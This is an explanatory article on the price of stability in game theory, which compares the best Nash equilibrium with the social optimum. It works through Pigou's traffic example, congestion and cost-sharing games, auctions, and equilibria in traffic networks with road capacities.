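# The Price of Stability: The Best Equilibrium Compared with the Social Optimum

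## Nash equilibrium, social cost and congestion games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The price of stability compares the best stable outcome of a game with the best possible outcome, where "best" means best for the group. Computer scientists introduced it in the early 2000s, in work on road traffic and on networks whose users share the cost.

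### Players, strategies and equilibria

In a game, each player picks one strategy from a list of possible choices. An outcome consists of every player's pick, and it gives each player a number, either a payoff (which the player wants to be high) or a cost (which the player wants to be low). For example, when commuters choose how to drive to work, the drivers are the players, the routes are their strategies, and a driver's cost is the travel time, which depends on how many others take the same roads.

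A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In symbols, let s be an outcome and let cost_i(s) be what player i pays in it. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every other strategy t open to i,

cost_i(s) ≤ cost_i(s with i's choice replaced by t).

The definition considers only one player switching at a time, so an outcome can be an equilibrium even if two players would both do better by switching together. The inequality is "at most" rather than "less than" because a player who would do equally well elsewhere has no reason to move.

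An equilibrium is pure if no player randomises. In a mixed equilibrium, players may choose strategies at random, and each player's probabilities minimise that player's expected cost given the probabilities the others use. Some games have only mixed equilibria. For example, suppose two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser always wants to switch, so no pure equilibrium exists, but if both toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

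An outcome that is stable in this sense is not necessarily good. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, and the same holds for the column player, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each, but either one would then defect to get 3.

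### Social cost and the price of anarchy

Mutual defection is worse for every player than mutual cooperation, so we can call it inefficient without weighing one player's loss against another's gain. Measuring how inefficient it is requires a single number for the whole group. The social cost of an outcome measures how bad it is for the group, and is usually the sum of the players' costs. The social optimum is the outcome with the lowest social cost, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

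Adding players' costs makes sense only when the costs are in a common unit. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, point out that a payoff sometimes only expresses a player's ranking of outcomes, and that the quantitative approach suits applications where the payoff stands for something concrete, such as money or network delay. Some authors define social cost as the largest cost that any player bears instead of the sum, and the two measures can rank two outcomes differently.

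The natural way to express the loss at an equilibrium is as the ratio of its social cost to the optimal social cost. Roughgarden and Tardos compute this ratio for a prisoner's dilemma with costs in place of payoffs. Each player bears a cost of 4 in the equilibrium and could bear 2 under coordination, so the social costs are 8 and 4 and the ratio is 2. With costs, the ratio is never below 1, and a ratio of 1 means no loss. With payoffs, as in the table above, a loss makes the ratio less than 1. The equilibrium there yields 2 in total and the optimum 4, which gives 1/2. In general, the cost ratio has no upper bound. If mutual defection in the dilemma costs each player 400 instead of 4, and cooperating alone costs 401, defecting is still the better choice whatever the other player does, and the ratio is 200. Bounds on inefficiency therefore always apply to some restricted class of games.

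A game may have several equilibria, so a ratio comparing equilibrium with the social optimum must specify which one it uses. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) used the worst. Its ratio, now called the price of anarchy, is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum. The paper called it the "coordination ratio". *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) credited Papadimitriou with the current name, which also appears in the abstract of the 2009 journal version of *Worst-case Equilibria*. Computer scientists already used worst-case ratios to the ideal result to measure what an algorithm loses by not knowing the future or by having limited computing time. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted the same kind of measure for what a system loses when nobody coordinates its users.

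Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied agents who send traffic over identical parallel links. Each agent picks a link, and its delay is the total traffic on that link. They defined social cost as the expected load of the busiest link, not the sum of delays. With two links and two agents who each send one unit, the optimum puts one agent on each link, for a maximum load of 1. Another equilibrium is for each agent to choose a link by tossing a fair coin. They then choose the same link half the time, which gives a maximum load of 2 instead of 1, so the expected maximum is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links, the ratio of the social cost at equilibrium to the optimum never exceeds 3/2, for any number of agents and any amounts of traffic. With m links, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to log m / log log m.

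The price of anarchy in the coin-tossing example also depends on the kind of equilibrium considered. If the two agents may not randomise, sharing a link is unstable, since either agent could cut its delay from 2 to 1 by switching to the other link. The only two pure equilibria put the agents on separate links, and the price of anarchy falls to 1. A price of anarchy is hard to interpret without knowing which equilibria and which social cost were used to calculate it.

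### Pigou's two roads

The best-known calculation of a price of anarchy uses an example that the economist Arthur Pigou gave in 1920. A very large number of drivers, who together make up one unit of traffic, travel from a suburb to a station by one of two roads. The first road is long and wide and takes one hour regardless of traffic. The second is short and narrow and takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it.

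The narrow road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less whenever anyone stays off it. So in equilibrium every driver takes it, x equals 1, and the average delay is one hour.

Now suppose a planner could assign the routes. If a fraction x goes on the narrow road, those drivers take x hours each and the remaining 1 − x take one hour each, for an average of

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1.

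The derivative, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take thirty minutes, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Half the drivers are better off under the plan than in the equilibrium, and none are worse off.

The plan is not stable, because a driver on the wide road would switch to the thirty-minute alternative, ignoring the delay this imposes on others. When a fraction x of drivers is already on the narrow road, one more driver experiences a delay of x but adds 2x to the total: the driver's own x, and another x spread in tiny amounts over everyone already there. Total delay is lowest when 2x equals the wide road's delay of 1, but drivers consider only their own delay, so they compare x with 1.

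The ratio depends heavily on how steeply the delay rises. If the narrow road takes x² hours, the equilibrium is unchanged, but the best split has an average delay of about 0.615, and the ratio rises to about 1.63. Roughgarden (2007) shows in *Routing Games* that with a delay of x to the power p, the ratio grows without limit as p increases, because a planner who diverts a small fraction of the traffic can nearly eliminate the delay on the narrow road, while selfish drivers keep filling it. In 2001 Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if every road's delay is a linear function of its traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in a network of any size or shape, so two roads are enough to produce the worst case.

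### Congestion games

Pigou's example belongs to a family in which most of the work on the price of stability has taken place. In a congestion game there is a set of resources, and each player chooses a set of them, such as the roads that make up a route. Each resource's cost to a user depends only on how many use it. If n_e players use resource e, each of them pays c_e(n_e) for it, and a player's total cost is the sum over the resources it uses. Adding up all the players gives a social cost of

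Σ n_e · c_e(n_e), over all resources e.

In a congestion game, the cost of a resource to each user depends only on how many players use it, not on who they are. The definition allows this cost to rise with the number of users, as on a road, or to fall, as when users split the fixed price of a cable.

Congestion games with finitely many players always have a pure equilibrium, so the theory doesn't have to rely on randomized strategies. Roughgarden proves this for routing and gives an example showing that a pure equilibrium may not exist if the players control different amounts of traffic. In the example, two players, one with one unit of traffic and the other with two, cross a small network with four possible routes. Whichever route the large player chooses, the small player's best reply gives the large player a reason to switch, so no pair of choices is stable.

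### Tiny users and finitely many players

Pigou's drivers are so numerous that no single driver noticeably affects a road. This version of the model treats traffic as a fluid, and an equilibrium is a flow in which every route in use is at least as fast as any alternative. A network may have several such flows, but in the basic model, where delays vary continuously and never fall as traffic grows, they all have the same total delay. Roughgarden and Tardos credit this result to Beckmann and colleagues, who worked on traffic equilibria in the 1950s.

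The proof takes an indirect route. For a flow f that puts traffic f_e on road e, define

Φ(f) = Σ ∫ c_e(x) dx, with each integral running from 0 to f_e.

Shifting a small amount of traffic from one route to another changes Φ by that amount times the difference between the two routes' delays. No small shift can therefore lower Φ exactly when no driver has a faster route, which is the condition for equilibrium. Because delays never fall as traffic grows, Φ is convex (bowl-shaped), so a flow that meets this condition minimizes Φ. If there are two different equilibria, both minimize Φ, so Φ must be constant along the straight line between them. This can happen only if each road's delay is the same in both equilibria. Every driver then faces the same travel times in either one, and the total travel time is the same.

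The argument fails when the number of players is finite. Feige (2024), in *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy*, shows this on Pigou's network with two drivers. The wide road has a delay of 2, and the narrow road has a delay equal to the number of drivers on it. If both drivers use the narrow road, each has a delay of 2 and would have the same delay on the wide road, so neither gains by switching. This is an equilibrium with a total delay of 4. If they split, the driver on the wide road has a delay of 2 and the other has a delay of 1. The driver on the wide road would still have a delay of 2 after switching, and the other driver's delay would rise to 2, so this is also an equilibrium, with a total delay of 3.

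Roughgarden presents an example with a larger gap, in which four players travel on a triangle of roads. Each player can reach its destination directly or by way of the third corner. If all go direct, each has a delay of 1 and the total is 4, which is also the social optimum. If all take the detour, two players have a delay of 3 and two have a delay of 2, for a total of 10, and again no player gains by switching alone. The price of anarchy is therefore 5/2, well above 4/3, the most it can be when each user is tiny and delays have the same linear form.

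In any congestion game with linear delays, an equilibrium's social cost is at most 5/2 times the optimum's, which Hoefer (2019) proves in a few lines in *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*. In an equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone to the route it would have in the social optimum. Summed over all players, these conditions imply that the equilibrium's social cost is at most the total of the costs each player would have after switching alone. For linear delays, that total is at most 5/3 of the optimal social cost plus 1/3 of the equilibrium's. So 2/3 of the equilibrium's social cost is at most 5/3 of the optimum's, which gives the factor of 5/2.

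In both examples the bad equilibrium depends on ties, since each player would do equally well by moving. Bad equilibria can also exist without ties. For example, two drivers choose between two roads, each with a delay of 3 times the number of drivers on it. Each driver lives next to a different road and has an extra delay of 1 to reach the other. If each driver takes the nearer road, each has a delay of 3, for a total of 6. If each takes the farther road, each has a delay of 4, for a total of 8. This is still an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would share a road and have a delay of 6. Both would have to switch at once to reduce the total to 6.

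If we replace each driver with many tiny drivers who make up the same total traffic, the bad equilibrium disappears. A single tiny driver who returns to the near road adds negligible congestion there and cuts their delay from 4 to 3, so others follow. A full-size driver doubles the congestion on the road they join, and this penalty for moving can allow a bad equilibrium to exist alongside a good one.

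In the basic model with tiny users, the price of anarchy describes every equilibrium, but with finitely many players it describes only the worst. On the triangle of roads it equals 5/2, even though the equilibrium in which players take the direct routes is optimal. It would also equal 5/2 in a game where every equilibrium was that bad. A second ratio, the price of stability, distinguishes the two cases by comparing the best equilibrium with the optimum. This comparison is older than the one with the worst equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou noted in 1999 that earlier research had used the best equilibrium because it aimed to bring users close to the optimum through some implicit coordination.

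## Definition of the price of stability and its difference from the price of anarchy

The price of stability of a game is the social cost of its best Nash equilibrium divided by the social cost of the social optimum. If C(s) is the social cost of outcome s, then

price of stability = (lowest C(s) among equilibria) / (lowest C(s) among all outcomes),

price of anarchy = (highest C(s) among equilibria) / (lowest C(s) among all outcomes).

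The two ratios have the same denominator and differ only in which equilibrium they use in the numerator. Roth (2025), in *The Price of Anarchy and Stability*, describes the price of anarchy as measuring how bad things can get and the price of stability as measuring how bad they must get. Players may avoid a bad equilibrium, but they lose at least as much at any equilibrium as at the best one. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues introduced the name "price of stability" in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, first presented in 2004. Some of them had earlier used the term "optimistic price of anarchy".

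Social cost in these formulas need not be the sum of the players' costs. In *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (2026), for example, the players are facilities choosing where to locate, and the social cost is the cost to their clients. If the optimum has zero social cost, Roughgarden and Tardos set the ratio to 1 when the equilibrium also has zero social cost, and to infinity otherwise.

### From one game to a class of games

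Most theorems concern a class of games, such as all congestion games with linear delays. The price of stability of a class is the largest value that the ratio takes, or approaches, over the games in it. The definition therefore takes the best equilibrium in each game, and then the worst case over all games in the class.

If the price of anarchy of a class of games is 2, every equilibrium of every game in the class costs at most twice the optimum. A price of stability of 2 is a much weaker guarantee, because it means only that each game has at least one equilibrium within that bound, and the others may be far worse. Roughgarden and Tardos give two reasons for studying the price of stability anyway: in some applications no useful bound on the price of anarchy exists, and a designer who can propose an outcome would naturally propose the best equilibrium.

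The price of stability of a class of games is high if even one game in the class has only bad equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, so the price of stability, like the price of anarchy, has useful bounds only for restricted classes. Authors often state it as a function of a parameter of the class, usually the number of players.

### Costs and payoffs

When players have payoffs instead of costs, the best equilibrium is the one with the highest total payoff, and authors differ on which value to divide by which. Roughgarden and Tardos always divide the equilibrium's value by the optimum's, which gives 1/2 for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs. Dinitz and Ephraim (2017), in *Reception Capacity Through Perfect Domination*, divide the optimum by the equilibrium for payoffs, which keeps the ratio at 1 or above and gives 2 for the same game. Both numbers mean that the players get half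 of the optimal total payoff.

For payoffs, the choice of numerator affects how to read a theorem. If the optimum is in the numerator, a larger ratio means a larger loss, and the price of stability is never greater than the price of anarchy. If the equilibrium is in the numerator, a smaller ratio means a larger loss, and the price of stability is at least as large as the price of anarchy. An upper bound on the loss can therefore appear as an upper bound on the ratio in one paper and a lower bound in another. All the payoff ratios below put the optimum in the numerator, which makes them easier to compare with cost ratios.

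### Three examples

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is both the best and the worst, so the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 2. They are also equal in Pigou's example, at 4/3.

The ratios separate in a coordination game, in which two players want to make matching choices.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 5, 10 |

Top and Left is an equilibrium because either player would get 0 by switching alone. Its total payoff is 3. Bottom and Right is an equilibrium for the same reason, and its total of 15 is the highest in the table. The price of stability is therefore 15/15 = 1, and the price of anarchy is 15/3 = 5. Both players prefer the second equilibrium, but neither can reach it from the first unless the other switches too.

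The gap can also grow with the number of players. Anshelevich and colleagues consider k players who all need to connect the same two points. Each player can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If everyone uses the cheap link, the total cost is 1, which is optimal. Each player pays 1/k and would pay k by switching, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone uses the expensive link, the total cost is k. Each player pays 1 and would still pay 1 by switching, so this is also an equilibrium. The price of stability is therefore 1, while the price of anarchy is k.

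The bad equilibrium doesn't depend on the tie. Roughgarden and Tardos set the price of the cheap link at 1 + ε, slightly above 1, so a player who moves there alone is strictly worse off. The price of anarchy is then k/(1 + ε), which is still close to k.

In a game with k players, the price of anarchy under this cost-sharing rule is at most k. At an equilibrium, any player could switch to its route in the optimum and pay at most the full cost of the links on that route, which is no more than the cost of the whole optimal network. Since no player gains by switching, each already pays at most that much, and together they pay at most k times the optimum. The two-link example reaches this limit even though one of its equilibria is optimal, so the price of anarchy alone would be misleading about the game.

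### When the ratio is 1

In a game with finitely many outcomes, the price of stability is 1 exactly when at least one social optimum is an equilibrium. If an optimum is an equilibrium, no other equilibrium can be better, so the ratio is 1. Conversely, if the ratio is 1, the best equilibrium has the same social value as the optimum, so it is also an optimum.

*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) has examples where the price of stability is 1 and where it is higher. Agents with positions on a line sort themselves into groups, and each agent's cost depends on its group. In one version, two agents from different groups may swap places if both gain. For several cost functions, every such swap lowers the social cost, so none is possible at an optimum. Every optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. In another version, a single agent may jump to a different group.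 The paper gives an instance with a unique optimum, of social cost 14, which some agent would gain by leaving. Any equilibrium therefore has a higher social cost, and the price of stability is above 1.

When social cost is the sum of the players' costs and the optimum is not an equilibrium, some player can lower its own cost by changing strategy. The total cannot fall below the optimum, so the change must raise the other players' combined cost by at least as much as that player's cost falls.

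### How bounds pass between the two ratios

The best equilibrium is never worse than the worst one, so

1 ≤ price of stability ≤ price of anarchy.

An upper bound on the price of anarchy is therefore also an upper bound on the price of stability. A lower bound on the price of stability is also a lower bound on the price of anarchy, because the worst equilibrium of a game is at least as bad as the best one.

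The most informative combination is an upper bound on the price of anarchy with a matching lower bound on the price of stability. Dinitz and Ephraim come close to this for a game played by n radio nodes, each of which decides whether to broadcast. A silent node receives a message only if exactly one of its neighbours broadcasts, because simultaneous broadcasts interfere. A broadcaster's payoff is the number of neighbours that receive its message minus the number that don't, and the value of an outcome to the group is the total number of messages received. Dinitz and Ephraim proved that the price of anarchy grows no faster than √n, and they constructed networks in which the price of stability is at least of order √n / log n. In these networks, choosing a better equilibrium therefore cannot avoid most of the loss, which matching bounds on the price of anarchy alone would not have shown.

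Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, show that the price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal in a model of online advertising. Bidders compete for many items at once, and a separate auction for each item awards it to the highest bidder, who pays the amount bid. Each bidder picks a single number between 0 and 1, called a pacing multiplier, and bids that fraction of its value for every item. The social welfare is the total value of the items to the bidders who win them, so at the optimum each item goes to whoever values it most. Both prices are e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least 63% of the optimal welfare, and in some auctions even the best equilibrium achieves barely more than that.

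The proof of the upper bound considers what bidders would gain by deviating at random. Suppose an item sells for p at the equilibrium, and the bidder who would win it at the optimum values it at v. Suppose this bidder draws a new multiplier T between 0 and 1 − 1/e, with probability density 1/(1 − t). The bidder wins the item whenever Tv is at least p, and then gains (1 − T)v from it. The density cancels the factor 1 − T, so the expected gain from the item is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p. At an equilibrium no multiplier beats the current one, so a random choice of multiplier can't either. Summing over all bidders and items, the bidders' total gain at the equilibrium is at least (1 − 1/e) times the optimal welfare, minus the total of the prices. Welfare equals the bidders' gains plus the prices, so it is at least (1 − 1/e) times the optimum.

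For the lower bound, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues need auctions in which every equilibrium is bad. The smallest interesting case has one large bidder and three items, each worth 1 to that bidder. Nobody else wants the first item. Two identical rivals value the second at just over 1/2, and another two value the third at just over 2/3. By bidding nothing, the large bidder gets the first item free and gains 1. To win the second as well, it must bid just over 1/2 on every item, including the first, for a gain of slightly less than 2 × 1/2 = 1. Winning all three requires bids of just over 2/3, for a gain of slightly less than 3 × 1/3 = 1. At any equilibrium, the large bidder can't win the contested items for less, because a rival would outbid it, so it leaves them to the rivals. Every equilibrium therefore has a welfare of about 1 + 1/2 + 2/3 = 13/6, compared with an optimum of 3, for a ratio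 of about 1.38. Larger auctions of the same form, with about 1.72 contested items for each free one, bring the ratio as close to e/(e − 1) as desired. None reaches it, so the definition for a class has to include values that the ratio only approaches.

### Games without a pure equilibrium

The ratio is undefined if a game has no equilibrium of the chosen kind, because it then has no numerator. This happens in the pacing auctions with only two bidders and two items. Bidder 1 values the items at 1/2 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1/2 and 3/10. When bidder 2 wins the first item and bidder 1 wins the second, both gain by lowering their bids, until bidder 1 can win both items for almost nothing. Bidder 2 then outbids bidder 1 on the first item, and the two keep raising their bids in response to each other. Once bidder 2's multiplier passes 5/12, bidder 1 does better by bidding low and winning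 only the second item, and the cycle starts again.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues exclude such auctions when they compute the ratio. This is consistent, but it means that the e/(e − 1) bound applies only where a pure equilibrium exists.

Another option is to specify which outcome to use when none is stable. Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, study players who each hold one data point and want to estimate an average. Pooling data improves the estimate, but sharing has a privacy cost, which players can reduce by adding random noise to their data. Each player decides whether to join the pool and how much noise to add. For some combinations of privacy costs, no group of participants is stable. Bassily and colleagues then assume that nobody shares and each player relies on its own data point. They use the social cost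 of that outcome as the numerator, so the ratio compares no cooperation with the optimum. This works well because not sharing is a realistic fallback. In an auction, the equivalent would be selling nothing, which has zero welfare and would make the ratio infinite.

A third solution is to allow mixed equilibria, which always exist when the numbers of players and strategies are finite. This changes the ratio even in games that have pure equilibria.

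### Dependence on the kind of equilibrium

Counting more outcomes as equilibria never raises the price of stability, because the best of a larger set is at least as good, and never lowers the price of anarchy, because the worst is at least as bad. The coordination game above also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the row player chooses Top with probability 10/11 and the column player chooses Left with probability 5/7. The players often fail to match, so the expected total payoff is only about 2.34. Counting this equilibrium raises the price of anarchy from 5 to about 6.4 and leaves the price of stability at 1.

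In the game of Chicken, an example from the University of Edinburgh's *Inefficiency of equilibria* (2026), the price of stability falls. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The optimum is for both drivers to swerve, for a total of 12, but either driver would then rather go straight. In the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other doesn't, so the total is 9 and the price of stability is 12/9, or about 1.33. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, and the expected total is about 9.33. Counting mixed equilibria lowers the price of stability to about 1.29.

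A trusted mediator can lower the ratio further. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying. Suppose that half the time the mediator tells both drivers to swerve, and otherwise it tells one of them, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. A driver told to swerve knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other will swerve too, and expects 14/3 from either choice. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by going straight or 6 by swerving. The expected total is 10.5, and the ratio falls to about 1.14.

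A broader definition of equilibrium makes an upper bound on the price of anarchy stronger, since the bound has to hold for more outcomes. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, looks for bounds that extend in this way to mixed and correlated equilibria, and to the behaviour of players who are still experimenting. An upper bound on the price of stability becomes weaker under a broader definition, because the good equilibrium it guarantees may be of a less convincing kind. Roughgarden and Tardos explain that research on the price of stability usually considers only pure equilibria because a mixed equilibrium may randomise over outcomes that aren't themselves stable, and it's unclear how to propose it to the players as a single outcome. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, both drivers swerve 4/9 of the time, and each of them would then regret not going straight.

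### Ratios below 1

Whether the ratio is the best equilibrium's cost divided by the optimum's, or the optimum's payoff divided by the best equilibrium's, it should never be less than 1, since no equilibrium can beat the best of all outcomes. This relies on two assumptions that don't always hold. One is that the optimum is best by the same measure that the ratio uses. Bassily and colleagues also compute their ratio for the variance of the estimate, and this version can be below 1 because their optimum minimises social cost, which includes privacy as well as accuracy.

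The other assumption is that the benchmark covers every outcome that can occur at an equilibrium. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a case in which it doesn't. A platform with a fixed budget pays people who choose to contribute, and each contributor has a private cost. The benchmark is the most valuable group whose total cost fits within the budget. The equilibria are coarse correlated equilibria, a broader class than correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, an outcome is drawn at random, and no player would do better on average by committing to a fixed choice before the draw. Players who use certain simple learning algorithms end up in these equilibria.

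Suppose the budget is 1 and there are two possible contributors, each worth 1 to the platform with a cost of 0.6. Together they would cost 1.2, so the benchmark allows only one, for a value of 1. The platform pays a lone contributor 1 and pays two contributors 1/2 each. Now let both contribute with probability 2/3, and each contribute alone with probability 1/6. A contributor gains 0.4 when alone and loses 0.1 when the other joins too, which averages out to zero, so never contributing would be no better. Always contributing would be worse, because it would add a loss of 0.1 whenever the other would have contributed alone. The expected value to the platform is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so the ratio of the benchmark to this value is 0.6. As the cost of contributing approaches 1/2 from above, a suitable choice of probabilities brings the ratio as close to 1/2 as desired.

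The equilibrium beats the benchmark because the two have different constraints. The platform's payments stay within the budget in every draw, but the contributors' total cost stays within it only on average, since their gains in some draws offset their losses in others. A pure equilibrium can't beat the benchmark, because each contributor's payment must cover its cost. The total cost is then at most the budget, so the benchmark already includes that group of contributors.

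Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when a group's value is the sum of its members' values, the ratio is at least 1/2 under any payment rule that stays within the budget. If an equilibrium's costs fit the budget on average, its value is at most what a planner could achieve if allowed to hire people for a fraction of their work. The planner's best option is to hire some people fully and at most one partially. Those hired fully fit within the budget together, so their combined value is at most the benchmark. The person hired partially would fit within the budget alone, so their value is also at most the benchmark. The equilibrium's value is therefore at most twice the benchmark.

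## Schulz and Stier Moses on traffic networks with limited road capacity

In the basic traffic model, where each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, every equilibrium has the same total delay, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal. The two ratios can differ when roads have limited capacity, because the network can then have many equilibria. The worst of these can be arbitrarily bad even if all delays are linear. In *On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks*, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2003) therefore studied a good equilibrium rather than the worst one.

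Their two-page paper appeared in the proceedings of a January 2003 computer science conference. It extends Roughgarden and Tardos's work on selfish routing to roads with capacities, and shows that the social optimum can send some drivers by a much slower route than others making the same trip. In the doctoral thesis *Selfish versus Coordinated Routing in Network Games*, Stier-Moses (2004) describes the 2003 result on capacities as covering differentiable delay functions for which traffic multiplied by delay is convex. By May 2003 the theorem was in lecture slides, *Effective Route Guidance in Traffic Networks* (Schulz and Stier, 2003), with a proof for linear delays.

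A year later, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) proved the bound for a much wider range of delay functions in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* and added a comparison with doubled traffic. They wrote of "the best equilibrium" rather than the "price of stability", and they called the value of 4/3 for linear delays a price of anarchy, on the assumption that drivers end up in one particular equilibrium.

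### Equilibria when roads can be full

Traffic engineers usually describe a road's delay by a polynomial fitted to data. The polynomial gives a finite travel time for any amount of traffic, so a model can put more cars on a road than would fit. One remedy is a formula that rises to infinity as traffic approaches the road's capacity, but Correa and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which this led to unrealistically long travel times and roundabout routes. The alternative is to set an explicit upper limit on each road's traffic. Public transport models need similar limits, and *Computing User Equilibria for Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Hard Vehicle Capacities* (2024) applies them to the vehicles that passengers board.

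A route is full if at least one of its roads is at capacity. A flow is a capacitated user equilibrium if it respects every capacity and no driver could make the same trip faster by a route that isn't full. Without capacities, this is the ordinary equilibrium condition.

For example, suppose two units of traffic travel between the same two towns. One road takes 1 hour and has room for one unit, and the other takes 2 hours and has unlimited room. At equilibrium, one unit is on each road and the total delay is 3. The drivers on the slow road would like to switch, but the fast road is full. Without capacities, drivers making the same trip always have the same delay at equilibrium, but here some take twice as long as others.

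Under this definition, a route counts as full even for a driver who is helping to fill it. If a slow route and a fast route share a full bridge, a driver could switch to the fast route without adding any traffic to the bridge, but the definition doesn't count this as an available move. Correa and colleagues also consider a stricter condition, under which no small group of drivers on one route can cut its delay by moving together to another route without exceeding any road's capacity. Fewer flows meet this condition, so the price of stability could be higher under it. The examples and the main bound below hold under both definitions.

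### A network with an arbitrarily bad equilibrium

Correa and colleagues use an example to show how bad an equilibrium can be. One unit of traffic travels from S to T. Drivers can go through town A, through town B, through both using a shortcut that takes no time, or along a direct road that always takes M hours, where M is greater than 2. The roads from S to A and from B to T each take x hours when x units of traffic use them, and each has a capacity of 1/2. The roads from A to T and from S to B each take 1 hour and have no capacity limit.

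| Route | Delay in hours | Limited roads used |
|---|---|---|
| S–A–T | traffic on S–A, plus 1 | S–A |
| S–B–T | 1, plus traffic on B–T | B–T |
| S–A–B–T | traffic on S–A, plus traffic on B–T | both |
| Direct | M | none |

At the social optimum, half the drivers go through A only and half through B only. Each driver has a delay of 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, so the total is also 3/2. Both limited roads are full, so drivers could switch only to the direct road, which is slower. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

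Now suppose half the drivers take the shortcut. Each of them has a delay of 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1 and takes up space on both limited roads, so together they fill both. The other half have to take the direct road. No driver can gain by switching, so this is also an equilibrium, and its total delay is

1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · M = (M + 1)/2.

The price of anarchy is this total divided by 3/2, or (M + 1)/3, which grows without limit as M increases. If M is 299, the total travel time in the worst equilibrium is 100 times that in the best.

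The drivers on the direct road can't switch to another route unless the drivers on the shortcut make room. The shortcut drivers have no reason to, because their delay is 1 hour now and would be 3/2 hours in the better equilibrium. But if everyone starts in the better equilibrium, nobody can take the shortcut, because the limited road at its other end is already full.

### The equilibrium that minimises Beckmann's function

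The natural way to bound the price of stability is to find the best equilibrium and compare it with the optimum, but this can be difficult because the set of capacitated equilibria can have an awkward shape. Correa and colleagues give an example in which two groups of drivers, each with two units of traffic, make different trips but can both use a central road. That road takes 1 hour and has a capacity of 2. The first group's alternative also takes 1 hour, and the second group's alternative takes x hours when x units use it.

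In one equilibrium, the first group fills the central road and the second group is stuck on its own road with a delay of 2 hours. In another, the first group stays off the central road and half of the second group uses it, so both of the second group's options take 1 hour. Halfway between these two flows, the central road carries one unit from the first group and half a unit from the second. It has spare capacity, so those in the second group who face a 1.5-hour delay on their own road would switch to it. The average of two equilibria is therefore not always an equilibrium, so the standard methods for minimising a function over a convex set don't apply. Stier-Moses describes the best equilibrium as difficult to compute.

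The proof avoids this problem by using an equilibrium that is easier to describe. Without capacities, the equilibria are the flows that minimise Beckmann's function Φ, the sum over all roads e of the integral of c_e from 0 to f_e. With capacities, we can minimise Φ over the flows that respect them. Correa and colleagues call the result a BMW equilibrium, after Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, and Stier-Moses's thesis calls it a Beckmann user equilibrium. It exists whenever some flow can meet the demand within the capacities. Because Φ and the set of permitted flows are both convex, a computer can find such an equilibrium efficiently.

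A flow that minimises Φ within the capacities is a capacitated equilibrium, because if a few drivers could switch to a faster route with spare capacity, switching them would lower Φ.

The converse is false, because a flow can be stable against individual switches without minimising Φ. In the network with the direct road, the good equilibrium minimises Φ at 5/4, while the bad equilibrium gives 1/4 + M/2, which is larger whenever M is greater than 2.

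### Proving the bound

The proof starts from an inequality that characterises the Beckmann equilibrium. Let f be this equilibrium and let x be any other flow that meets the demand and respects the capacities. Every mixture of f and x is also permitted, so we can move a small fraction ε of the way from f towards x. To a first approximation, this changes Φ by

ε · Σ c_e(f_e) · (x_e − f_e).

The change can't be negative, because f minimises Φ. Therefore

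Σ c_e(f_e) · f_e ≤ Σ c_e(f_e) · x_e.

The left side is C(f), the total delay at the Beckmann equilibrium. The right side is the total delay x would have if every road kept the delay it has under f. So with delays fixed at their equilibrium values, no permitted flow has a lower total delay than f.

The bad equilibrium in the previous example fails this test. With delays fixed at their equilibrium values, the optimal flow would have a total delay of 3/2, compared with (M + 1)/2 for the equilibrium. The inequality rules out such equilibria because it covers moves by many drivers at once, including those who would have to give up their places on a full road.

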